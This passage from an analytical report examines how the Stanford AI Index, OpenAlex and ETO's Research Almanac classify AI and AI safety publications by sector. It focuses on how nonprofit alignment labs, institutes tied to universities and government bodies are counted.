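- **Some known papers are incomplete.** The formula can't correct for nonprofit coauthors that OpenAlex has missed on papers with a known affiliation.

Alignment labs would not be visible in this chart even if the data were complete. If the unknown share is 39.3%, about 157,000 of the 2024 papers have a known affiliation. Adding 100 papers from nonprofit alignment labs would raise the nonprofit share from 4.64% to about 4.70%.

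### From eight types to five sectors

OpenAlex has eight institution types, while the AI Index's global chart has five sectors. Presumably, education becomes academia, company becomes industry, and nonprofit, government and other keep their names. The appendix has no table showing where the remaining types (healthcare, archive and facility) go. Stanford HAI publishes the raw data behind its charts, which may include one.

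Hospitals, museums and national laboratories could all be in "other", but 3.3% seems low for the world's total across all three. Stanford HAI may have put hospitals under academia, or national laboratories under government. Either choice would be defensible, but readers need to know which it made to compare the AI Index with another source. OpenAlex also mislabelled some universities as funders in 2025, which adds to the uncertainty because "funder" has no obvious sector.

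This matters little for METR or Redwood Research, which should count as nonprofits under any sensible mapping if OpenAlex has matched their papers. It matters more for safety institutes because they belong to the government sector, whose size could change considerably depending on whether it includes national laboratories.

### Highly cited papers and notable models

The AI Index also reports sectors for the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year, using different rules. According to the appendix, the team starts with the 150 most-cited papers in OpenAlex, narrows them to 100 using citation data from Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar as well, and checks and standardises the affiliations. This is much more careful than the method for the full corpus, and it is feasible because there are so few papers.

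Each of these papers goes into one of four groups: academia, industry, industry-academia collaboration or other. The "other" group includes nonprofits, government bodies and all other combinations, such as a university working with a nonprofit. A highly cited alignment paper by a nonprofit lab would therefore count as "other" whether or not it had a university coauthor.

The industry group excludes papers that also have authors from other sectors, so its trend is easy to misread. According to the chapter, industry's contributions fell sharply, from 19 papers in 2022 to six in 2024. But Google alone contributed to seven of the 2024 papers and Microsoft to five, so at least one of Google's papers must be in another group. Some of the fall could come from companies publishing with universities more often.

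A third set of rules applies to notable AI models. The data come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that selects models for reasons such as state-of-the-art results, historical significance or high citation rates. Of the 95 models from 2025, 87 (91.6%) came from industry, five from industry-academia collaborations, two from other sources and one from academia. The previous edition, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2025), reported an industry share of nearly 90% for 2024.

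Epoch AI counts a model as a collaboration when at least 30% of its authors come from companies and at least 30% from universities, according to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026). A model with seven company authors and three university authors qualifies, but one with eight and two does not.

This helps explain why the sector chart shows only one model from academia, while the chapter's chart of organisations shows four from Tsinghua University and three from the University of Illinois. According to Our World in Data, Epoch AI's categories also include "Non-profit" and "Research Collective", but Stanford HAI's sector chart has only "other" for them.

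The table shows how the three sets of rules treat the same authors.

| Authors | All AI publications | 100 most-cited papers | Notable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A university and a company | One credit for each sector | Collaboration | Collaboration if each has at least 30% of the authors |
| A nonprofit alone | Nonprofit | Other | Other |
| A nonprofit and a university | One credit for each sector | Other | Unclear |

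The model counts also depend on when the data were copied. Epoch AI updates its data daily (*Data on AI Models*, 2025), and the chapter uses a copy from 12 February 2026. That copy gives 50 US and 30 Chinese models for 2025, while Stanford HAI's web summary of the chapter gives 59 and 35.

Industry can account for 91.6% of notable models but 11.5% of publications because training a leading model takes a lot of computing power, which companies are more likely to have, and most papers don't introduce a notable model. Most alignment papers don't either, so industry's share of notable models is very weak evidence of who does alignment research.

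### Safety research in the AI Index

The chapter's chart of topics covers machine learning, computer vision, pattern recognition, natural language processing, generative AI, knowledge-based systems, evolutionary computation, multi-agent systems, logic and reasoning, and robotics. The chart has no line for alignment or safety. Alignment papers in the corpus presumably count under machine learning or natural language processing.

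A separate chapter, Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), covers safety using a different corpus, the papers accepted at AAAI, AIES, FAccT, ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS. In 2025 those six conferences accepted 1,521 papers on responsible AI, 19% more than in 2024. Of these, 641 were about security and safety, 462 about fairness and bias, 405 about transparency and explainability, and 248 about privacy and data governance. A paper can count under more than one topic.

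The team finds these papers by searching for keywords. A language model then checks most of the matches, and people check the matches from ambiguous keywords such as "bias". The keywords for security and safety include "safety", "red teaming" (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave), "cybersecurity" and "fraud detection". "Alignment" is not among the keywords in the appendix, and "interpretability" is listed under transparency.

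The figure of 641 is therefore a poor measure of alignment research. It can include a paper on detecting credit card fraud and leave out one on interpreting a model's internal workings. A paper on faulty reward signals could be missing from all four groups if it contains none of the keywords.

The figures by country also need care. The US count fell by exactly half, from 788 papers in 2024 to 394 in 2025, while China's rose from 322 to 812. The chapter describes this reversal as consistent with China's lead in AI publications overall. But the US drop is strange in a year when the total grew by 19%, and the appendix doesn't explain how the team assigned these papers to countries. A change in the data could partly explain the drop.

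The chapter presents these counts under the heading "RAI in Academia", but the conferences also accept papers from nonprofits and from companies such as Google DeepMind. Stanford HAI breaks the counts down by subtopic, conference and country, but not by sector. The AI Index therefore reports sector shares for AI as a whole and the number of safety papers, but not academia's or industry's share of safety research.

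## CSET's Research Almanac: counting AI safety papers

ETO's *Research Almanac*, last updated on 11 August 2026, counts AI safety papers from journals, conferences and preprint servers worldwide, whereas the AI Index counts them from six conferences. The Almanac's AI safety page ranks the countries, organisations and companies that publish the most. It has no separate rankings for nonprofits or government bodies, even though ETO's data classify many organisations by type.

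### The Merged Academic Corpus

The Almanac uses the Merged Academic Corpus, a database of more than 280 million articles. ETO lists five sources for it:

- OpenAlex
- The Lens, a commercial database
- Semantic Scholar, a large open database
- arXiv
- Papers with Code, a free platform for machine learning papers

The list of sources changes over time. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) lists six as of December 2024, including the commercial database Web of Science. ETO has since removed Web of Science, which reduced the number of publications by about 7%, according to its *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* (October 2025). ETO found that the loss affected regions and fields fairly evenly. Its July 2026 documentation for a related dataset no longer mentions Papers with Code.

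The same paper often appears in several sources, or as both a preprint and a conference paper. ETO merges two records if they share at least two of the following: title, abstract, reference list and DOI (a permanent identifier for publications). One of these is enough if the year or the authors' surnames also match. The merged record combines the author information from all its sources, so a preprint with no affiliation on arXiv may get one from Semantic Scholar. It also keeps the earliest year, whereas the AI Index uses the year of the latest version.

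Licences prevent ETO from releasing the corpus, so outsiders can't check how it handled a particular lab's papers, as they can in OpenAlex.

### How an organisation gets its type

ETO used to rely mostly on affiliations that its sources had already matched to organisations. Since October 2025 it has used its own software to match the original affiliation text to organisations and add a ROR identifier if the organisation has one. ETO says the new method outperforms the old data and added more than 3 million organisation affiliations. Some publication counts went down because the software also corrected errors. ETO's announcement gives no error rates.

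ETO then assigns each organisation one of five types: Education, Company, Nonprofit, Government or null (unknown). It takes the type from ROR and assigns null to every organisation without a ROR identifier. A new lab can easily lack one, since ROR usually expects published research before it adds a record.

The invented Fernhill Alignment Institute, a US nonprofit, shows what this means for a paper written entirely by one organisation's staff.

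| What ETO has | Total for AI safety | Country count | Organisation count | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The institute's name and a ROR identifier | Included | US | Fernhill | Nonprofit |
| The institute's name but no ROR identifier | Included | US, if the software can identify the country | Fernhill | Null |
| No affiliation text | Included | None | None | None |

Without a ROR identifier for the institute, its paper would be missing from a count of nonprofit research but could still be included in the count for the United States. The country is less certain for obscure organisations, as 28% of the distinct organisations in the corpus have no country listed.

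The table of organisations lists only ten, and the tenth has 326 papers. A small nonprofit lab would not appear in it even if the data were perfect.

ETO's four named types leave no obvious place for ROR's other five, which include facility (such as national laboratories) and healthcare. ETO's documentation gives no rule for converting these types, and its documentation for research clusters lists the same four. The simplest reading is that the other five become null. If so, null includes both labs that ROR has never listed and well-known hospitals with complete records, so not all organisations in the group are obscure. ETO could instead count national laboratories as government and hospitals as nonprofit or education, which would make those sectors larger.

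OpenAlex can add a research centre's papers to its university's total, but ETO doesn't link organisations to their parents. ETO could therefore count papers from "Google Research" and "Google Cloud Services" under two organisations unless the matching software treats both names as Google.

### What counts as AI safety

ETO defines AI safety research as work focused on making AI systems do what they are intended to do, with few harmful side effects, in real-world use. It wrote the definition with subject experts at CSET and made it broad on purpose. The definition normally includes:

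- alignment with human values and intentions
- ways to specify a system's goals or rewards
- monitoring and control of AI systems
- robustness to malicious or unfamiliar inputs
- explainability
- unwanted bias
- testing of systems in the settings where people use them

It normally excludes research agendas, studies of AI research itself, most work on privacy, and theoretical arguments about what fairness or ethics should mean. Papers on public policy are less likely to count, as are papers that mainly reframe a problem or pose questions for future research. ETO's rule is to leave out papers whose relevance is unclear.

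These rules favour alignment research that tests a method on an existing system. A paper on a better way to learn rewards from human feedback would clearly qualify. A conceptual paper on why future systems might deceive their developers could be excluded as a reframing of the problem, and an agenda for studying such deception would normally be excluded too. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio and colleagues, would probably not qualify either, because it mostly recommends research priorities and policies. Measurements of what AI systems can do, such as METR's work on long tasks, are borderline because they inform decisions about safety but don't necessarily test whether a system is safe in use.

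If nonprofits and independent researchers write proportionally more conceptual papers than universities and companies do, the definition will understate their share, but ETO's data can't show whether this is the case.

Much of the research the definition includes isn't alignment research in the usual sense. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* (2024) names five themes among the notable groups of safety papers: data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and out-of-distribution detection (recognising inputs unlike the training data). A share of AI safety papers calculated from the Almanac can therefore reflect work on fairness and robustness more than work on alignment.

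### How accurate is the classifier?

To apply the definition at scale, ETO trained a classifier in three steps.

1. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each as AI safety or not. Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of them, and the two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time.
2. The team wrote 83 simple rules, mostly based on keywords, and used them to give rough labels to a larger set that included 15,000 unlabelled AI articles.
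3. It trained a statistical model on the rough labels and tested it against staff labels.

Measured against the staff labels, the model had a precision of 73.1% (the share of its safety tags that were correct) and a recall of 79.8% (the share of safety papers it found). At those rates, for every 1,000 papers the model tags as safety, about 731 are safety papers and 269 are not, and it misses about 185 other safety papers.

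| Group | Papers |
|---|---|
| Tagged as safety, correctly | 731 |
| Tagged as safety, wrongly | 269 |
| Safety papers that the model missed | 185 |
| All real safety papers (731 + 185) | 916 |

Missed papers and wrongly tagged papers largely cancel out in the total, which is only 9% too high, but they may still distort sector shares. Suppose nonprofits wrote 10% of the 916 real safety papers, or about 92. If the model misses half of those, and none of the wrongly tagged papers come from nonprofits, the measured nonprofit share falls to 46 out of 1,000, or 4.6%.

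The test set also had a much higher share of safety papers than AI research as a whole. ETO reports an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 76.3% for safety papers and an average of 82.5% across safety and other papers, so the score for other papers must be 88.7%. Together, these figures imply that about 31% of the test papers were about safety and that the model wrongly tagged about 13% of the others as safety papers.

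If the model made that error across all AI research, it would tag at least 13% of AI papers as safety. ETO's published figure is about 2%, so the error rate must be much lower in practice. ETO chose many of the labelled papers for their possible connection to safety, which makes them harder to classify than a typical AI paper. Precision across the full corpus could therefore be well above or below 73.1%. Someone with access could measure it by reading a random sample of tagged papers.

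The 75% agreement between people is a more basic limit. If two people each labelled a random 31% of papers as safety, they would agree about 57% of the time by chance. The 256 papers may have had a different proportion of safety papers, but 75% is still low for a category that people use to compare countries and organisations.

### What the Almanac has found

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, published on 30 April 2025, reports about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or roughly 2% of all AI research. The number published each year grew by 312% over the period, but AI research as a whole also grew. Authors from the United States appeared on 30% of the safety articles, European authors on 18% and Chinese authors on 12%.

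These are whole counts. ETO includes only papers with an English title or abstract, which leaves out an unknown amount of Chinese research.

The current page, ETO's *AI safety*, covers 2019 to 2024. It lists 11,829 articles for the United States, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles overall. The table compares this release with the two earlier ones. "Most cited" means the 10% of articles from each year with the most citations.

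| | 2024 release | April 2025 release | Current page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years covered | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 | 2019–2024 |
| AI safety articles | About 30,000 | About 45,000 | About 56,000 |
| US share | 40% | 30% | 21% |
| Chinese share | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| US share of most cited | 58% | 44% | 30% |
| Chinese share of most cited | 20% | 18% | 16% |

The current page has no figure for Europe as a whole, but Germany has 5% and the United Kingdom 4%.

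Safety's share of AI research may have risen slightly above 2%. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* (2026) counts nearly 200,000 articles on AI and medicine, roughly 10% of English-language AI research. That implies about 2 million AI articles, of which 56,000 safety articles would be nearly 3%.

### Why did the US share fall?

The US share has almost halved in three releases that cover mostly the same years. This may be because other countries published more or because ETO's data changed.

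Missing affiliations lower every country's share, because ETO keeps papers without a known country in the total. The shares of the ten leading countries on the current page add up to at most about 58% of safety articles, and their true combined share is lower because some papers count for several countries. Over 40% of the articles must therefore come from other countries or have no known country.

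The drop in the US share from 40% to 30% is too large for one new year of research to explain easily. The published percentages imply about 12,000 US articles in the 2024 release and 13,500 in the next, an increase of 1,500, while the total rose by 15,000. The later release dropped 2017 and added 2023. If growth was steady, 2017 had about 2,200 articles, so 2023 must have added about 17,200. Even if every 2017 article had a US author, the US share of the new articles would be only about 22%. With a more realistic 40% for 2017, the share would be about 14%.

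The actual American share of research is unlikely to have fallen that much in a year. ETO's change log shows no new matching method between these releases, so a more likely cause of the drop is that many recent papers had no affiliation recorded yet. ETO warns that data for the latest two years may be materially incomplete. ETO could also have added older papers from other countries, or papers with no known country.

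The evidence that the data changed is stronger for the drop from 30% to 21%, because the number of US articles also fell, from about 13,500 to 11,829. This time 2024 replaced 2018, which should have increased the US count, since US output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024 according to the current page. The count most plausibly fell because ETO's figures for earlier years had changed.

Assuming steady growth, the current data would give about 10,700 US articles for 2018 to 2023, a fifth fewer than the April 2025 release had for the same years. If the total for those years is still about 45,000, the revision alone would lower the US share from 30% to about 24%, accounting for six of the nine percentage points.

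The new matching software probably caused part of this, since ETO said that some counts would fall. Removing Web of Science may have contributed by taking away affiliations for papers that remain in the corpus through other sources. OpenAlex's loss of affiliation data in late 2025 could also have contributed, although OpenAlex had repaired much of it before the Almanac's latest update.

Still, some of the change is real. The growth rates on the current page all come from one version of the data, and the US rate is the lowest among the ten leading countries. Chinese output grew by 365%, Germany's by 139% and the United Kingdom's by 119%. The ratio of US to Chinese articles fell by almost two thirds between 2019 and 2024. Missing affiliations would explain that drop only if they had become much more common on US papers than on Chinese ones.

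The United States probably produces a smaller share of AI safety papers than it used to, but the fall from 40% to 21% greatly overstates the change. A direct test would compare the same years in old and new copies of the data. ETO's *Country AI Activity Metrics*, first released in December 2024, gives yearly counts of AI research articles by country. Anyone with a copy from before October 2025 could at least measure how the new method changed the US share of all AI papers.

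### Leading organisations and companies

In the April 2025 release, Google, Carnegie Mellon University and Stanford had the most AI safety articles. Tsinghua University in Beijing came fifth, and the rest of the top ten were American. ETO's current rankings are rather different.

| Rank | All organisations | Articles | Companies | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carnegie Mellon University | 646 | Google | 363 |
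| 2 | Tsinghua University | 588 | Microsoft | 326 |
| 3 | Chinese Academy of Sciences | 494 | IBM | 241 |
| 4 | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 452 | Amazon | 194 |
| 5 | Stanford University | 445 | Tencent | 162 |
| 6 | University of California, Berkeley | 412 | Alibaba | 125 |
| 7 | Google | 363 | Meta | 124 |
| 8 | Georgia Institute of Technology | 358 | Robert Bosch | 93 |
| 9 | Technical University of Munich | 340 | Nvidia | 83 |
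| 10 | Microsoft | 326 | Baidu | 76 |

Google went from first place to seventh, and Carnegie Mellon now has nearly twice as many articles. One new year of papers could hardly explain these changes. The new matching software may put some of Google's papers under separate names, which would lower the company's rank without any change in its research.

Seven of the ten leading organisations are universities, two are companies and one, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is a state research organisation. All ten together account for at most 8% of the articles, and the ranking favours large institutions, so it doesn't show what share of all safety papers universities write.

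The company list shows how broad ETO's definition is. It includes Bosch, which makes car parts and industrial equipment, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Bosch could have many papers on how reliably cars recognise objects, which would count as robustness. OpenAI and Anthropic both have dozens of safety papers in the conference data behind *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, which uses a narrower definition and includes papers up to 2026. The companies building the most advanced models also publish some of their safety work as reports on their own websites, which the Almanac may not include.

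The ROR rule can also affect this list. A company without a ROR identifier has a null type, so it would presumably be missing from the company ranking no matter how much it published.

None of these tables gives academia's or industry's share of AI safety research, but others could estimate it from data ETO has released. ETO's *Emerging Technology Overlay for OpenAlex*, a free dataset updated monthly, contains tags from the same AI safety classifier for papers in OpenAlex. An analyst could combine these tags with OpenAlex's institution types, which keep hospitals and national laboratories separate. Classifier errors and missing affiliations in OpenAlex would still affect the estimate, but anyone could check it paper by paper.

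## Nonprofit alignment labs

How a nonprofit lab appears in OpenAlex's statistics depends first on whether it has a ROR record. Of the nine organisations in the table below, only the Allen Institute for AI and Mila, both far larger than a typical alignment lab, have a confirmed record.

### Legal forms and registry records

METR and EleutherAI both describe themselves as nonprofits. EleutherAI builds openly available language models and has 15 full- and part-time staff. Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* also describes Redwood as a nonprofit. FAR.AI, another safety research organisation, is a 501(c)(3), the main US category of tax-exempt charity, according to Longterm Wiki's *Far Ai Inc*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations, has been tax-exempt since April 2001, according to Longterm Wiki's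 *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) is also tax-exempt but much larger. ProPublica's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence* puts AI2's 2024 spending at $145 million, about 17 times FAR.AI's $8.6 million.

The other three, Mila, Apollo Research and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), are harder to classify. Apollo tests whether AI systems secretly pursue their own aims, and IAPS is a policy research group.

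| Organisation | Legal form | ROR record and type | Linked works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute for AI | Nonprofit | Yes, nonprofit | 17 in DataCite |
| Mila | Nonprofit tied to universities | Yes, type not found | Not found |
| METR | Nonprofit | Not found | Not found |
| Redwood Research | Nonprofit | Not found | Not found |
| FAR.AI | Nonprofit | Not found | Not found |
| MIRI | Nonprofit | Not found | Not found |
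| EleutherAI | Nonprofit | Not found | Not found |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation since January 2026 | Not found | Not found |
| IAPS | Project of the charity Rethink Priorities | Not found | Not found |

"Not found" means there is no confirmed record or count. A record could still exist, perhaps under an unexpected name, and ROR publishes a new release about once a month.

The figure of 17 works comes from DataCite's *Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence*. DataCite registers permanent identifiers for research outputs and helps run ROR. Its count is implausibly low for an institute with AI2's budget, probably because few DataCite records contain AI2's ROR identifier. OpenAlex matches the affiliation text instead, so it should find many more works.

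If METR has no ROR record, OpenAlex can't attribute any papers to it, and its type in ETO's data would be null. Requesting a record is free, and ROR receives about 1,000 individual requests a month.

### What the nonprofit share mostly measures

ROR defines research organisations broadly, including those that fund, manage or publish research as well as those that carry it out. It lists the Mensa Education and Research Foundation, the charitable arm of a society for people with high IQs, as both a "funder" and a "nonprofit". AI2 is also in the "nonprofit" category.

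Foundations that only make grants rarely appear on bylines and so add little to a count of papers, while large research societies such as Max Planck add a great deal. The AI Index's nonprofit share for 2024 (4.6%) corresponds to at least 7,200 papers. If each of the nine organisations above had published 20 of these, their 180 papers would make up at most 2.5% of the nonprofit total. Doubling their output would add no more to that total than a 2.6% increase across all other nonprofits.

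Older figures don't help much either. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes its charts as covering academic, corporate, government, medical and other institutions, and names no nonprofit category. Nonprofit labs' papers presumably went under "other". The categories also overlapped, with 89.6% of US papers from 2019 counted as academic and 19.2% as corporate, so subtracting the named categories from 100% doesn't give the nonprofit share.

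### Projects without a legal entity

Some alignment groups are not separate legal entities. Under fiscal sponsorship, an established charity accepts donations for a project and takes legal responsibility for it. Rethink Priorities, a think tank registered as a charity in California, does this for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). It handles the institute's operations, and its board has final authority over it. Rethink Priorities also used to sponsor Apollo Research. According to Apollo's donation page, gifts would go to Rethink Priorities, which would assign all of the money to Apollo.

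ROR's rules allow a sponsored project to have its own record, but a curator could reasonably treat a group that answers to another charity's board as part of that charity.

Whether a paper is matched to IAPS or to its sponsor, Rethink Priorities, makes no difference to sector shares, because "nonprofit" is the defensible type for IAPS and presumably the type Rethink Priorities would have too. The choice would matter in a ranking of organisations, where matching papers to the sponsor would credit it with the work of every project it hosts. The worst outcome is when a project has no record and its authors list only the project's name, because the paper then can't be matched to the sponsor either.

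The decision would affect sector shares if the host were a university, because papers matched to the host would then count as academic.

Projects can also separate from their host organisations. METR began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate nonprofit in December 2023, according to METR. Both organisations are nonprofits, so the sector stays the same, but an analyst who searches affiliation text for "METR" will miss papers the team wrote as ARC Evals.

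### Institutes tied to universities

Mila calls itself a "major university research centre". It grew out of a collaboration between the Université de Montréal and McGill University, and it hosts professors from several other institutions. Mila's *Media Resources* also describes it as a non-profit organisation. Both descriptions can be true, since "university research centre" refers to who does the research and "non-profit" to the institute's legal form.

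ROR doesn't treat institutes of this kind uniformly:

- ROR's *International Computer Science Institute* gives that institute the type "nonprofit" and lists the University of California, Berkeley as a related organisation.
- ROR's *McGovern Institute for Brain Research* gives the types "facility" and "funder" and lists the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as the parent.
- ROR's *International Laboratory on Learning Systems* gives the type "facility" to a Montreal laboratory with six parents, among them McGill, France's CNRS and Mila itself.

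A paper that names only the Montreal laboratory could therefore appear in OpenAlex's totals for all six of the laboratory's parent institutions. A search by sector would find the paper only under "facility", even though the parent institutions include universities and a government body.

Mila can defensibly be classified as either "nonprofit" or "education", and the effect of that choice depends on the counting rule. In the conference data behind *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, Mila led 46 safety papers. Suppose each paper also named one university and no other organisation. If Mila is classified as "education", academia gets all 46 papers under any counting rule. If Mila is classified as "nonprofit", whole counting gives 46 to academia and another 46 to nonprofits. Fractional counting by organisation gives each sector 23.

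"Education" seems the better category for Mila when studying where researchers work, since its professors hold university posts. "Nonprofit" would be better for studying how institutes are governed. Mila led so many papers that its classification could easily change the nonprofit total by more than the entire output of a small lab such as EleutherAI.

### A lab that became a company

In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. It expected demand for its safety research and evaluations to grow beyond what it could meet as a nonprofit. It raised money from investors and set up a team to build products, starting with tools for monitoring AI agents. The new company bought intellectual property from the nonprofit at a price set by an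 outside valuation firm.

The new structure keeps some features of the old one. Two seats on the planned larger board are reserved for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. Philanthropy will still fund some of the research. But a public benefit corporation can distribute profits to its owners, so the right type is "company" for papers written after the change and "nonprofit" for earlier ones.

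An OpenAlex institution record has only one type, so it can't show that an organization changed from a nonprofit to a company. If Apollo had published 30 papers as a nonprofit and then 10 as a company, a single record would place all 40 under the same type.

| How the database handles the change | Nonprofit papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| It uses Apollo's legal form at the time of each paper | 30 | 10 |
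| It changes the type on the existing record | 0 | 40 |
| It leaves the old type in place | 40 | 0 |

Changing the type would make it look as if a company had been doing the work since 2023. A separate record for each legal entity would solve the problem in principle, but authors write "Apollo Research" either way, so the software would also have to use the date. Even then, it could misclassify a paper that staff wrote in 2025 and published in 2026. The nonprofit may also continue to exist and fund work on evaluations.

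Besides Apollo, Luthien is also becoming a public benefit corporation, with one director whom an outside body can elect. If more labs follow, a chart that classifies labs by their current type could show industry's share of alignment research in past years rising from one release to the next, even with no new papers.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI started as a nonprofit and later created a commercial arm that capped investors' returns. On 28 October 2025 it announced that this arm would become a public benefit corporation. According to *The OpenAI Governance Transition*, the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change on several conditions, including that a nonprofit foundation would continue to govern the company. OpenAI said the foundation would hold equity worth roughly $130 billion.

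Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company, elects some of its directors.

"Company" is the sensible type for OpenAI today. Although a nonprofit governs it, classifying it as a nonprofit would be misleading because its researchers work for a business that sells AI models and has investors. OpenAI's earliest papers are the exception, since they came from a nonprofit.

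The choice has large effects because these companies publish much more safety research than most nonprofit labs. In the conference data mentioned above, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic together appear on safety papers 232 times. OpenAI accounts for 74 of those appearances, so moving it to the nonprofit sector would reduce the three companies' total by 32%. Moving both OpenAI and Anthropic would reduce it by more than half.

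ETO's tracker of private-sector AI research includes both OpenAI and Anthropic, and it covers OpenAI's nonprofit years too. ETO's *OpenAI* lists 166 AI articles from 2015 to 2025, of which 20 are about safety. ETO's *Anthropic* lists nine AI articles up to 2024, of which four are about safety. Neither company has enough safety articles to be among the ten in the Almanac's ranking, where the last has 76.

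The tracker's figure for Anthropic is much too low to be an accurate measure of the company's research. The tracker also estimates that Anthropic has about 11 AI workers, which suggests that some of the tracker's data are old or badly incomplete.

### When a university co-author hides the nonprofit

When a database fails to record the nonprofit on a joint paper with a university, the counting rule determines how much credit moves to academia. Suppose four researchers at the fictional Fernhill Alignment Institute, including the first author, write a paper with one colleague at a university. The table shows who gets the credit when Fernhill has a ROR record and when it doesn't.

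| Counting rule | Fernhill has a record | Fernhill has no record |
|---|---|---|
| Whole counting | Nonprofit 1, academia 1 | Academia 1 |
| Fractional counting by author | Nonprofit 0.8, academia 0.2 | Academia 0.2, unknown 0.8 |
| Fractional counting by author, known affiliations only | Nonprofit 0.8, academia 0.2 | Academia 1 |
| First-author counting | Nonprofit 1 | Unknown 1 |

Fractional counting normally gives academia the right share of credit, but it overstates that share if the analyst divides credit only among authors with known affiliations. If only one in five authors on a paper has a known affiliation, and it is a university, the university gets five times the credit it should.

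Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023), in *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, avoided the problem by reading the affiliations on 100 papers from EMNLP 2022, a leading conference on language processing. They sorted organisations into academia, nonprofit and industry, and counted government institutes as academia. They classed a paper as industry if any author had a company affiliation, and as nonprofit if it had at least one nonprofit author but no company authors. They reasoned that one such author would probably give the whole team access to that organisation's resources.

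This rule classified 50 papers as academic, six as nonprofit and 44 as industry. It would classify the Fernhill paper as nonprofit, but adding one author from Google would make it industry research. The six nonprofit papers therefore exclude any that a nonprofit wrote with a company. When Aitken and colleagues repeated their main analyses, classifying each paper by the sector of most of its authors instead, the results changed only slightly.

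### The case for a third sector

Counting nonprofits as a separate sector would at least show how much these labs publish. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) uses fractional counts to compare academic and corporate papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. It attributes 438 papers on safety and reliability (63%) to academia and 255 (37%) to companies. Its table has no nonprofit column. If nonprofits had written another 77 papers, academia's share would be 57%, companies' 33% and nonprofits' 10%.

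Nonprofit labs also differ from universities in that they generally don't teach degree students, and many rely on donations. Contributions made up 95.7% of FAR.AI's revenue in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki. Anyone deciding whether to fund universities or independent labs needs to know what each produces, which a combined "academic" figure doesn't show. Since ROR already records nonprofits as a separate type, adding the sector to a chart takes little extra work once the labs have records.

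One objection is that the sector would be too varied to be informative, and that its size would depend on how curators classify institutions like Mila. These are good reasons to publish a list of the sector's alignment labs and count them separately.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) added papers from a list of 35 labs and some individual authors to its collection of AI safety research. The named sources include METR, Redwood and MIRI, but also Anthropic, Google Research, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and a series of workshops at a machine learning conference. This is a sensible way to find safety papers that a keyword search would miss, but anyone using the list to calculate sector shares would still have to classify each source.

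### The case for grouping by independence

Legal form is a poor guide to how much of the evidence about AI safety comes from the companies that build the systems, which is what many readers want to learn from industry's share. IAPS accepts no money from for-profit organisations. METR is also a nonprofit, but it works with AI developers on evaluations and incident investigations. Apollo Research evaluates developers' models and does joint research with them, as it did before it became a company. A chart by legal form groups METR with IAPS and Apollo with Anthropic, even though METR and Apollo are much more alike.

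An alternative is to group papers by their authors' ties to developers. The first group would contain developers' own work, the second work by outsiders who received money or special access from a developer whose systems they studied, and the third everything else. Papers by METR and Apollo on tests of unreleased models could then fall in the same group, whatever the two organizations' legal forms.

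Access and money need separate labels because they create different risks. A lab that depends on a developer for access to unreleased models may hesitate to publish something that would lose it future access, even if the developer gives it no money. But without that access, it might not be able to do the research. Treating every paper that relies on such access as compromised would penalise some of the most useful outside scrutiny.

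The definition of access should include only access that other researchers can't get. In the sample that Aitken and colleagues studied, 87 of the 100 papers used at least one pre-trained model, and companies had produced nearly all such models. If using a company's published model counted as dependence, most university research on language models would be dependent too.

The term "developer" also needs a definition. EleutherAI, a small nonprofit, trains and releases its own language models, so a rule that counts every organization that trains models as a developer would group it with OpenAI. Restricting the group to developers that sell their models would avoid this, but it would also exclude any nonprofit that trained a very powerful model.

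The main practical difficulty is that bylines don't show these ties. Aitken and colleagues, who looked only at affiliations, warn that academic authors may have industry funding, which makes their count of industry's presence a lower bound. To find such ties, an analyst would have to read acknowledgements, funding statements and policies such as the conflict-of-interest norms Apollo Research published in November 2025. Authors don't always disclose everything, so "no known tie" would be a more accurate label than "independent".

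Classifying organisations by hand is unrealistic for a corpus of 258,000 AI papers, so a nonprofit sector based on ROR types is the best available option. Alignment research is small enough for people to check a sample of a few hundred papers by hand. They could record each organisation's legal form on the date of publication and any ties to developers in separate columns, so that readers who disagree about what counts as independent could recalculate the shares.

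## Government safety institutes

The government share of AI publications is a poor measure of how much safety institutes publish, because large national research organisations dominate the category. Stanford HAI attributes 12.4% of AI publications in 2024 to government, or at least 19,500 papers. If ten safety institutes had each published 50 papers that year, they would have produced at most 2.6% of that total.

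### What the government category contains

CNRS, OpenAlex's example of a government institution, has the ROR types "funder" and "government", according to Rogue Scholar's *Centre National de la Recherche Scientifique (CNRS)*. The Chinese Academy of Sciences has the same two types. *Fueling China's Innovation* (McFaul, Dohmen and colleagues, 2024) describes the academy as a network of research institutes, universities, companies and think tanks. ROR's *Chinese Academy of Sciences* (2018) lists about 120 child organisations, including an Institute of Automation, an Institute of Software and several botanical gardens.

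Organisations like this probably account for most of China's 25.1% government share, which is roughly 11,500 papers. Stanford HAI names no Chinese body in its description of the world's safety institutes.

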